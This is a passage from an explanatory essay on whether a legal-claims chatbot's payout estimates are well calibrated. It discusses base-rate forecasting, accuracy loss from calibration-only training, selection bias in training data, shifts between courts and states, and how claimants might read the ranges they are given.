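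If the chatbot had no claims data, it should say that the figures come from memory and give a wider range. How much wider would depend on its record for similar questions answered from memory. If results had exceeded its top figure in 30 claims out of 100, it should not say that only 10 in 100 will exceed it.

### Calibrated but useless

A model could meet most of these standards by giving every injured person the same estimate. In the example of 100 claims, a forecaster who quotes the base rate every time gets 87% of the possible improvement in the Brier score. Taking the witness into account as well improves the score by only another 0.01, so a model trained on such claims could easily learn to quote only the base rate.

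Even that would help a claimant who would otherwise hear an inflated figure, though it wouldn't help a claimant whose claim was unusually strong. It would also be hard to tell whether a model had gone further, because a test would need about 300 claims for a gain of 0.01 to be twice its expected sampling error.

Training a model for calibration alone can make it less accurate. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when a model was trained only to minimise its expected calibration error, the error fell almost to zero, but the model was right only 25% of the time, no better than random guessing. A balanced version of the method cut the error from 0.195 to 0.090 without this loss of accuracy.

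Calibration also cannot supply missing information, as the Polymarket test showed. If the facts of a claim are weak evidence of what it will pay, a well-trained model will give a wide range, which may disappoint the claimant.

### Selected outcomes and new courts

A model trained on an unrepresentative sample of outcomes will be calibrated to that sample, not to the full population. Suppose 20% of all claims pay nothing, but the figure is 40% among claims that close within a year, because people drop weak claims early. A model trained only on claims that closed within a year will learn to estimate a 40% chance of no payment. It will appear very well calibrated when tested on other claims that closed that quickly, even though its estimate is twice the rate for all claims.

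Turtel and colleagues guarded against this in their test by keeping only questions originally scheduled to close before they assembled the data. They describe this rule for the test questions but not for the training questions. Waiting for nearly all the legal claims filed in a given period to close could take years, and by then the awards might be out of date.

Calibration learned in one place may not carry over to another. The models trained by Damani et al. and Bani-Harouni et al. lost much of their calibration on unfamiliar subjects, and a change of court could have a similar effect. Ranges based on Ohio claims, for example, would be far too low for New York. The guarantee behind a conformal range also no longer holds when the new claim comes from a different population. Developers could test for this by leaving whole states and the latest years out of the training data, then measuring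 how often the ranges contain the actual outcomes for those states and years.

### Whether people use the range

A good range helps only if the claimant takes it seriously. Saka cites two studies in which people received sets of possible answers from a conformal method. One found that the sets improved people's accuracy, but the other cautioned that they do not automatically lead to better decisions. *DiCal* (2026), which proposes another way to correct a model's confidence, warns that better calibration may lead users to trust answers that are still wrong.

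The readers in Band and colleagues' study had no stake in the answers and had been told to rely on the text. An injured person is more like the students who took the plaintiff's side in the motorcyclist's case and expected too much. A claimant who reads that 10 in 100 claims pay more than $45,000 might assume theirs is one of the ten.

The order of the figures could matter, and so could leaving out the highest one, though that would hide a real possibility. Researchers could test this by randomly giving claimants either a single figure or the full answer, then asking what they expect to receive and the lowest offer they would accept.
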